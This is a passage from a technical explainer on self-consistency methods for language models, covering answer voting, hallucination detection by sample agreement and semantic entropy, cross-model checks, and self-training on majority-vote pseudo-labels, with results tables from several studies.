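| B | Removes one copy of the largest number and returns the largest of the rest | 5 | 7 |
| C | Removes duplicates, then does the same as A | 5 | 5 |

All three programs give the same output on the first list, but on the second, only two agree. Measured agreement therefore depends on which inputs are used. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, note that developers often generate extra test inputs when the task description doesn't supply enough. Even with good inputs, the vote shows only that A and B behave alike. If the user wanted the second-largest distinct number, C would be correct but would still lose the vote.

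Outputs, like final answers, can differ in trivial ways. On ARCADE, a set of Python tasks from data-science notebooks, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 29.8% when the vote required identical outputs and 30.3% when rules also matched near-identical ones.

### Asking the model to choose

Most text cannot be run as code can, and for these cases Chen and colleagues proposed Universal Self-Consistency, which replaces the vote count with a second request to the model. The program samples several responses, usually eight, numbers them and puts them into one prompt. It then asks the model to select the most consistent response "based on majority consensus", and the model returns that response's number. In one example, the question asks for a list of names. No two lists matched, but the model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

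The table compares this method with greedy decoding and with an ordinary vote, which for code means execution-based voting. The last column shows the score from always picking the best of the eight responses. PaLM 2-L is a Google model, BIRD-SQL consists of database queries, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many about common misconceptions.

| Test and model | Greedy | Ordinary vote | Universal Self-Consistency | Best of eight |
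|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 57.2% |
| BIRD-SQL, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.4% | 45.6% | 45.5% | 53.3% |
| ARCADE, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26.0% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | – | 67.7% | 93.8% |

Where an ordinary vote is possible, letting the model choose a response works about as well and requires no code to extract answers or run programs. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers by 5.6 points. But at least one of the eight responses was truthful on 93.8% of the questions, so on about a quarter of the questions the model chose an untruthful response when a truthful one was available.

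The method also has practical limits. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues used 16 responses instead of eight, which they attributed to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. All the responses must also fit into one prompt. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) used 30 responses of up to 1,024 tokens each, or up to about 30,000 tokens in total, while the Llama-2 models in its experiments could read only 4,096. It instead compares two responses at a time and picks the one with the best average score against the others. Each comparison fits into a prompt, but 30 responses produce 435 pairs to compare.

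A more serious drawback for filtering data is that Universal Self-Consistency returns a choice without a vote count. It can choose a response that agrees with seven others or one that barely agrees with any, and the output looks the same in both cases.

Agreement may not be the best criterion for some texts. On GovReport, a set of long government reports, the summaries chosen as most consistent scored 40.2 for word overlap with expert summaries, compared with 38.8 for greedy decoding. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead, the score rose to 42.4.

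### Comparing learned vectors

In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) turn each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After the model finishes a response, the program appends six special tokens and runs the model on those tokens alone, reusing the stored computation for the preceding text. The vector is the average of the model's internal values at the six positions. Oh and Lee left the model unchanged and trained only the six tokens, which moved the vectors of responses with the same answer closer together and those of responses with different answers further apart.

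The program then measures the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between each pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It returns the response with the highest score

wᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ/0.5)

where N is the number of responses and j runs over all the others. The exponential gives close matches extra weight. Suppose three of six responses reach one conclusion, two reach another and the last one hedges between them. Let the similarity be 0.9 within each group, 0 between the groups and 0.6 between the hedging response and every other. A plain average would select the hedging response, with 0.60 against 0.48 for those in the largest group. With the exponential, the largest group wins by 3.48 to 3.32.

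The table gives average scores on six short-answer tests and five long-answer tests, with ten responses per question. The last two columns show the time each method adds to generating the responses.

| Model | Short: exact vote | Short: Universal | Short: Latent | Long: Universal | Long: Latent | Added time: Universal | Added time: Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 | 7.4% | 0.2% |
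| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 9.7% | 0.9% |

Latent Self-Consistency matches exact-match voting on short answers and uses much less compute than Universal Self-Consistency, but its advantage on long answers is under one point. It is far better at finding the majority. When GPT-4.1 grouped the long answers, Latent Self-Consistency had picked one from the largest group 92.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for Universal Self-Consistency.

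Finding the majority more reliably did not always produce better answers. With Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, Latent Self-Consistency picked the majority response more often than Universal Self-Consistency (94.1% against 86.5%) but a truthful response less often (48.8% against 50.6%). Oh and Lee suggest that a model that reads all the responses sometimes picks a more accurate one over the most common one. If so, part of the benefit of Universal Self-Consistency comes from the model's evaluation of the answers rather than from agreement.

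Unlike Universal Self-Consistency, the vector method gives a confidence score. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.22 on the free-text version of TruthfulQA and 0.14 on MATH, compared with 0.08 for the exact vote on MATH. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which rules out most commercial models.

### Checking one sentence at a time

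A biography can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so even the most typical of ten sampled biographies may contain hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) look for hallucinations by comparing each sentence of a response with other samples from the same prompt. They reason that a model tends to repeat facts it learned in training, while the details it invents vary between samples.

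In the most accurate version, a language model reads one sentence and one sample at a time and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. The program records xₙ = 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for an unclear reply, then averages over N samples:

score = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

Suppose a biography reports that a chemist was born in Leeds and won a medal. If 18 of 20 samples support the birthplace and four support the medal, the scores are 0.10 and 0.80, and the medal looks invented. But a sample that omits the medal also counts against it, so a true but minor fact can get a bad score. Another version reduces this problem by weighing only contradiction against support, using a small natural language inference model that classifies one text as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The version that needs the least computation looks for the word in the sentence that is rarest in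 the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style articles that GPT-3 wrote, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as one goes down the ranked list of sentences.

| Ranking | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
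|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The 93.4 is less impressive given that random guessing scores 73.0. The second column matters more for someone who wants to keep only true statements. SelfCheckGPT more than doubles the random score there, but many of the sentences it ranks as reliable are still false.

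Manakul and colleagues also compared the articles with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia page instead of with other samples. The correlation between the method's score for a whole article and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Agreement between samples was therefore a fairly good substitute for a reference text on this task.

### Semantic entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which would count as three answers if compared as text, even though they mean the same thing.

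The program samples several answers, ten in the main experiments, and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. Implication in only one direction isn't enough: "born in May 1951" implies "born in 1951", but the reverse doesn't hold. An inference model or a general language model makes these judgments. If pᶜ is the share of samples in group c, the semantic entropy is

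H = −Σᶜ pᶜ ln pᶜ

For ten samples that split 8/1/1, this is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639

and for a 4/3/3 split it is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.089

The second question therefore gets a higher warning score. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that computes each group's share from the model's token probabilities, but counting samples works about as well and requires only the generated text.

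Entropy carries slightly different information from the agreement rate, as these splits of ten samples show.

| Split | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 8/2 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 8/1/1 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4/3/3 | 40% | 1.09 |
| 4/1/1/1/1/1/1 | 40% | 1.75 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

A 4/1/1/1/1/1/1 split has higher entropy than a 4/3/3 split, even though its top answer leads by three votes instead of one, because entropy measures the spread of all the answers, while a vote depends on the gap between the top two.

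Long texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person might cover different topics, such as family in one and career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to every question and calculated the entropy of these together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

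*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims in another way. It sorts 25 samples by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 samples contradict the claim or all 25 support it. SelfCheckGPT would score the first case 1 and the second 0.

### How well the detectors work

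The usual measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the 2024 evaluation, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tests. Entropy over the exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few mistakes when given those passages.

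Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998. The program put these answers in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with five samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC on their question-answering tests for five of the detectors.

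| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities of one response | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on internal values | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy came last of these five on all four models, while the token probabilities of a single response did at least as well as the three methods that need extra samples. The order changes with the task. On math problems with Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81, token probabilities 0.78, and semantic entropy 0.51, barely above chance. The 2024 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable, because *OpenHalDet* includes multiple-choice questions and questions with the source passage attached,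 and it draws half as many samples. Even so, a developer can't count on 0.79 on a new task.

On its own benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 for semantic entropy, 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT, and 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 signals. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) found that the ranking of four detectors nearly reversed between two small compressed models, with simple word overlap first on one and third on the other. However, the models answered only 5 to 12 of the 200 questions correctly, so the reversal could be due to chance.

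Better formulas for measuring agreement from pairwise comparisons of a model's samples probably won't help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on known answers to predict errors from the full table of these comparisons. Its performance estimates the best that any method could do with the comparisons alone, and the best existing method was already close to that in each of their settings.

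### Errors that every sample repeats

The ceiling exists partly because a model can repeat the same false statement in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim their method at answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as a drug target that changes from one sample to the next. They exclude errors that a model has learned from false training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They count a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

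Tan and colleagues built test sets in which all the wrong answers were of one kind, to see whether detectors could find them. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and two datasets. P(True) is again the model's confidence in its own answer, and a probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal values for questions with known answers.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
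|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance at detecting consistent errors. These errors have an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible, while correct answers sometimes vary a little and so are rated more likely to be wrong. This follows almost directly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative because they don't compare samples. It suggests that a model's own signals are often much the same for a consistent error as for a fact.

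Using a stricter threshold when filtering text with these scores does not solve the problem, because it removes true statements that vary across samples before it removes a false statement that stays the same in every sample.

### Rewording the question and asking another model

One proposed remedy is to reword the question. In *SAC3* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues have a model write several versions of a question, check that each means the same as the original and compare the answers. This can expose an error that depends on a particular wording. It is less likely to expose a falsehood the model has learned, because every version of the question produces the same wrong answer, as with most of the high-agreement errors in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*.

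A second model offers more independent evidence. Xue and colleagues compared a model's samples with those from another model, which clearly raised their estimated ceiling. On trivia questions, even a weaker second model helped find errors made by Llama-3-70B. To save computation, they consult the second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. When agreement is high, the program accepts the answer without consulting the second model, so it never checks errors that the first model makes consistently.

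Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the second opinion is most useful in exactly those cases. They calculate two quantities from the average similarity between responses:

- own disagreement = 1 − similarity among the model's own responses
- cross-model gap = similarity among its own responses − similarity to other models' responses

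Total uncertainty is the sum of the disagreement among a model's own responses and the gap between their similarity to each other and their similarity to other models' responses. If a model's responses have a similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to those of other models, the disagreement is 0.05, the gap is 0.55, and the total is 0.60. A check based only on the model's own samples would pass the answer, but a check based on total uncertainty would flag it.

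Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two responses from each of the five models separated right from wrong answers better than ten responses from one model. Among the 5% of answers where a model's own samples disagreed least, the wrong answers had a significantly larger cross-model gap than the correct ones. The gap was most informative for tasks with a single right answer, such as factual questions and translation. When several good answers exist, two models can differ without either being wrong.

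Tan and colleagues have the second model read the first model's answer without generating any text, and a probe on the second model's internal values gives an error score. The final score is a weighted average of this score and the one from the first model's probe. On consistent errors, adding the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Some of this gain comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 checked answers from the 7-billion-parameter version, the best results came from giving the smaller model's probe zero weight.

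Cross-model checks depend on the models making different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. That is much less overlap than studies of multiple-choice tests found, but those studies counted only questions that both models got wrong. The larger Llama model probably answered many of the questions Qwen missed correctly, which lowers the figure. Free text also allows far more wrong answers than the three in a multiple-choice question, so two models that are both wrong are less likely to give the same answer. When they do, the cross-model gap is small and the check misses the error.

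## Keeping the solutions that reach the majority answer

When a question has a final answer that a program can compare, developers can turn the vote directly into training data. They start with questions that nobody has answered. For each question, a program

1. samples m solutions from the model,
2. takes the majority answer as the pseudo-label,
3. keeps every solution that ends in that answer and discards the others,
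4. optionally drops the whole question if the agreement rate is below a threshold.

The developers then fine-tune the same model, or a smaller one, on the remaining solutions. For the first five solutions to the pencil problem, this filter would keep samples 1, 2 and 4, which reach 14, and discard the other two, which reach 16 and 4. Because 60% of the solutions agree, the question would pass a 50% agreement threshold, but a 70% threshold would remove all five solutions, including the three correct ones.

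### The arithmetic of the filter

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions. Agreement is above the threshold on 6,000 of them, and 90% of the majority answers to those questions are correct. On the other 4,000, only 40% are correct.

| | Questions | Right labels | Wrong labels | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the threshold | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 | 90% |
| Fail the threshold | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 40% |
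| All | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |

Filtering raises label accuracy from 70% to 90%, but it leaves 600 wrong labels in the data and discards 1,600 correct ones. The remaining errors are systematic, because every solution kept for a mislabeled question trains the model on the same wrong answer.

Even without a threshold, the filter gives less weight to questions with low agreement, because it keeps fewer of their solutions. Suppose the program draws ten samples per question, and agreement averages 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, whether or not the majority is right. The first group then supplies 48,000 solutions and the second 16,000. About 77.5% of these solutions end in a correct answer, while 70% of the labels are correct.

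The filter checks only final answers, so it also keeps faulty solutions that happen to end in the right answer. A sixth solution to the pencil problem might contain the steps 144 − 18 = 136 and then 136 ÷ 9 = 14. Both steps are wrong, but the solution would still go into the training data.

In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) show that even a model trained using known answers can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer solutions with correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The trained model chose the right option 87.4% of the time, but the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, accepted its reasoning only 73.6% of the time. Asked when water freezes, for example, the model correctly chose 0°C but added that 32 is the boiling point in Fahrenheit.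 Such cases are common with multiple-choice questions because a model can pick the right option while misjudging the others.

To address this, they add the model's confidence in its reasoning, measured with P(True), to the training signal. This raised reasoning accuracy to 81.9% and answer accuracy to 88.3%. When no correct answers were known, preferring confident reasoning beat preferring frequent answers by 1 to 2 points on three of four tests and was half a point worse on hard MATH problems. The confidence still comes from the same model, so it can be high even when the reasoning is wrong. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) instead trains a separate classifier on a small amount of labeled data to tell sound reasoning from unsound.

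### Fine-tuning PaLM-540B on its own majority

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early test of the filter in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions per training question from PaLM-540B at temperature 0.7 and kept every one that reached the majority answer. They used no ground-truth answers, although the prompts contained a few worked examples written by people.

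Each kept solution became four training examples. Two contained the full reasoning and two contained only the final answer. In each pair, one example included example questions in its prompt. This variety was meant to stop the model from learning a single prompt format. One question could therefore produce up to 128 training examples.

The table gives accuracy before and after training. DROP tests numerical reasoning about a passage, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and ANLI-A3 tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another.

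| Test | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

After training, a single greedy solution on GSM8K was nearly as accurate as a majority vote had been before training, and it took a small fraction of the compute per question. The majority vote also became more accurate. If training had only made the model give its existing majority answers more often, a vote over many samples would have returned the same answers as before. The test questions were different from the training questions, so the model must have learned something that carried over to new questions. It also improved on six benchmarks that contributed no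 training questions, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on the algebra set AQuA.

Wrong pseudo-labels did not prevent these gains, and Huang and colleagues explain why with a plot of the majority answer's accuracy at each agreement rate on the GSM8K training questions. Accuracy rose with agreement, and they call the agreement rate well calibrated because it roughly matched the chance of being right. Wrong majority answers tended to have few votes, so few wrong solutions entered the data. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a more recent model on its training questions, where the chance that the majority answer is right falls almost linearly as its vote count falls. On GPQA, where high agreement often goes with wrong answers, the same filter would let in many more errors.

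Most of the benefit came from the reasoning text. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the final answers, GSM8K accuracy with one reasoned solution per problem rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, compared with 73.5% when the training data included the reasoning. Training on the large model's solutions also helped a smaller model, raising a 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above the 540-billion-parameter model's score before any of this training.

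### Pairs of frequent and rare answers

Fine-tuning uses only the kept solutions, but Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, developed by Prasad and colleagues, also uses discarded ones as examples of what to avoid. For each question, a program samples several responses, usually eight. It pairs a response y⁺ that has the most frequent answer with a response y⁻ that has the least frequent answer, and treats y⁺ as the better one. If all eight responses agree, the program samples eight more at a higher temperature to find a response to reject.

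Each pair has a weight that depends on the votes V for the two answers:

w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / k

In the first vote on the pencil problem, 14 had three votes and 16 had one, so a pair of these answers would have a weight of (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. With eight responses, a split of seven to one gives 0.75, while four to four gives 0 and the pair has no effect. The loss that training minimises is

−w log σ(β log[M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺)] − β log[M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻)]) − (w/|y⁺|) log M(y⁺)

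where M and M₀ are the probabilities under the model in training and under its starting version, |y⁺| is the length of the preferred response in tokens, and β is a constant, here 0.5. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than its starting version did. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on y⁺.

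Prasad and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama-3 8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Before this training, the model scored 41.2% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. The table gives its accuracy after one and two rounds of training, both with greedy decoding and with a vote over eight sampled solutions.

| Training signal | Round 1, greedy | Round 1, vote | Round 2, greedy | Round 2, vote |
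|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 48.7% | 70.0% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 53.5% | 63.9% | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| Pairs ranked by votes | 61.0% | 71.5% | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Pairs ranked by ground truth | 61.4% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| Votes and ground truth combined | 63.6% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 74.8% |

With greedy decoding, ranking by votes came within half a point of ranking by ground truth in both rounds. The first round is the fairer comparison, because in the second the vote-based method also trained on thousands of model-generated questions. Ranking by a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, did much worse, even though the reward model had been trained on GSM8K questions. It more often ranked a wrong response above a right one, while voting more often produced ties, which the weight removes.

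Greedy accuracy was moderately higher with the weight than when every pair counted equally, at 61.0% versus 58.5% after the first round and 63.9% versus 62.6% after the second.

### Where to set the threshold

Prasad and colleagues also varied the agreement threshold on the harder MATH problems, where the untrained model scored 14.5%. In the table, the accuracy margin is how much more often the preferred response was correct than the rejected one. They used the known answers only to measure this margin.

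| Threshold | Votes needed out of eight | Accuracy margin | Training pairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 18% | 6.7K | 15.4% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 44% | 2.4K | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57% | 1.8K | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 68% | 0.7K | 14.8% |

A threshold of 0.1 excludes nothing, since any answer has at least one vote. As the threshold rose to 0.5, the pairs became cleaner, which made up for having fewer of them. The pairs were cleanest at 0.7, but training on them hardly improved the model. Prasad and colleagues suspect that fewer than 700 pairs provided too little data and variety for a model of this size.

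The best threshold therefore depends on how many questions a developer starts with. With ten times as many, a threshold of 0.7 would leave about 7,000 pairs and might do better than 0.5. The table also gives only a rough estimate of the best value. With 5,000 test problems, the chance error on each score is about half a percentage point, so the one-point difference between 0.3 and 0.5 is only weak evidence that one is better than the other. The drop at 0.7 is much larger than the chance error.

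A threshold removes questions that are hard for the model, and these may be the ones it can learn most from. The best evidence comes from *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026). In its method, CANON, a frozen copy of the model is given one of the majority solutions and calculates next-token probabilities at every position in all the model's attempts at the question. The model learns to match these probabilities without seeing the majority solution. It therefore learns from every attempt, including those that reached a different answer.

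Three models were trained on questions without answers, then tested on the same questions. The table groups their accuracy by whether the original majority answer was right and whether it had at least half of the votes.

| Original majority answer | Cases | Change in single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, at least half of the votes | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Right, less than half | 239 | +21.5 points |
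| Wrong, less than half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

A threshold of 50% would have raised label accuracy from 75% to 96% in these data, leaving 41 wrong labels and discarding 239 right ones. But those 239 cases account for more than half of the total improvement, because there is little left to learn where most samples already agree on the right answer. When Gkountouras and colleagues applied this threshold, accuracy on 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) fell from 76.5% to 72.1%.

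This result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the kept solutions instead of using them as a reference. On the same 83 problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 66.0% before training, 66.5% after fine-tuning on majority solutions, and 66.4% after vote-based preference training. These gains are much smaller than the earlier ones. One reason is the small amount of data, since only 12 preference pairs passed the vote filter.

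Another reason may be that the earlier experiments used base models. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that two Qwen-1.5 base models improved in the first round partly because they learned to put answers in the required format. Some of Llama-3's jump from 41.2% to 61.0% might also reflect formatting rather than better reasoning. A model that already follows instructions has less formatting to learn.

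### Majority labels and known answers compared

How much accuracy developers lose by using majority answers instead of known ones depends on how often the majority is right. Gkountouras and colleagues compared CANON with a version whose frozen copy read a solution verified against the known answer. On the AMC problems, where the original model's vote was right 83.1% of the time, CANON scored 76.5% and the verified version scored 76.9%. On GPQA Diamond, where the vote was right 62.1% of the time, CANON scored 54.6% and the verified version scored 62.5%. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports that its method for training reasoning models did slightly worse with majority answers than with known ones, but still gained 6.14% on average over several Qwen2.5 models.

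In one experiment, majority labels did better. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a judge, a model that reads two responses to a question about an image and decides which is better. They started from Llama-3.2-11B, an open model that handles text and images. For each question with a short answer, they sampled 16 responses. If at least five agreed, they paired a response that gave the majority answer with one that gave another answer. The current judge then assessed each pair in both orders. They kept its written reasoning only if it chose the majority response both times, and trained the next version of the judge on that reasoning.

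Lin and colleagues ran the same process with pairs chosen by known answers. The judge trained on majority pairs was better by 8.6% on average on one benchmark's reasoning questions and by 9.5% on another's questions about images. They offer two explanations:

- **More data.** The judge confirmed the preferred response more often when votes had selected it, so more examples survived each round. When they cut the majority set to the size of the other, the resulting judge got worse, although a gap between the two remained.
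- **Unsound reasoning.** A judge can choose the correct response for a bad reason. In one example, it relied on style and overlooked a transcription error.

The first explanation has some experimental support. It also fits how the data was built, because a judge made from the same model will tend to favor that model's usual answers, right or wrong. The second explains why a known answer guarantees less than one might expect, but it does not explain why majority pairs would be better, because unsound reasoning can enter the majority set just as easily. The experiment covers one model and two groups of benchmark questions. It measures skill at comparing answers, which wrong labels may harm less than they harm skill at producing answers.

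Other evidence also suggests that a few false majorities do little damage. *MILES* (2026) describes a system that stores useful reasoning steps from high-agreement solutions and learns which ones to show GPT-4.1-mini on new problems. Removing the solutions with wrong answers made no significant difference on AIME 2025. However, the system learns from single steps, and many of these may be sound even in a solution that fails. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so it can reveal only large effects.

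The harm is easier to see when false majorities are common in one part of the data. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) fine-tuned the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers to 250 questions about charts, with eight samples per question. On some kinds of chart, notably scatter plots, the majority had usually been wrong from the start, and training made the model give its wrong answers more consistently. The size of this effect varied between versions of the experiment. On kinds of chart that were not in the training data, the model became more consistent but less accurate, so a developer who tracked only the agreement rate would have seen an improvement.

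### Repeating the process

Developers often repeat the filtering, using the newly trained model to generate the next batch of solutions. Unlike in reinforcement learning, each batch is complete before training on it begins, so the training is offline.

Wrong labels can build up from round to round. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues studied this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), using very small models that learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits and then labeled slightly longer problems for themselves. Without a filter, accuracy on six-digit multiplication was 13.7% after seven rounds. The filter that worked kept an answer only if at least four of five models agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the filter were right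 93.3% of the time. With this filter and a rule that removed suspiciously short outputs, the models could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly by round 31.

Those votes came from five models trained separately from different random starting points, so they shared fewer mistakes than five samples from a single model would. Most language-model experiments take their votes from a single model, so their filter is weaker than this one.

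A fixed agreement threshold also becomes less strict as a model grows more consistent. Prasad and colleagues raised theirs for the second round, from 0.5 to 0.7 on GSM8K and from 0.5 to 0.6 on MATH.

As a model's answers become more consistent, voting improves its accuracy less. On GSM8K, a majority vote over eight samples beat greedy decoding by 10.5 points after the first round of vote-based preference training and by 7.2 after the second. Prasad and colleagues give three likely reasons for the rise in agreement. The model becomes more accurate, preference training reduces the variety of its outputs, and training on majority answers makes each sample more likely to match the answer a vote would choose.

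The third reason follows from how voting works. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. A very large vote is right almost every time, a gain of 40 points over a single sample. If training on the majority answer raises single-sample accuracy to 90%, the same vote gains only 10 points. If the model was instead right 40% of the time, the same training might lower single-sample accuracy to 10%, and the large vote would be wrong both before and after. Smaller voting gains alone therefore don't mean that training failed. The gains shrank by a similar amount, from 11.5 to 8.3 points, when Prasad and colleagues ranked the pairs by ground truth.

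The loss of variety is a more serious problem, because an agreement filter never keeps a correct answer that is in the minority. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a hard question 10% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. The probability that at least one of 16 samples is correct is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If training on the wrong majority reduces the 10% to 2%, that probability falls to 28%, so a verifier that could pick out a correct solution would usually have none to choose from.

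Song and colleagues observed this kind of loss over repeated rounds on GSM8K. They filtered solutions by the model's own verdict on each one instead of by a vote. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. They suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and so shifted towards wrong ones. The benefit of filtering dropped almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues likewise gained less than half a point from a third round.

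Filtering by known answers can avoid this loss, since it keeps correct solutions even when they are rare. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Google's PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k at every k after training on solutions filtered this way, and its accuracy on MATH with a 64-sample majority vote rose from 44.0% to 48.8%.

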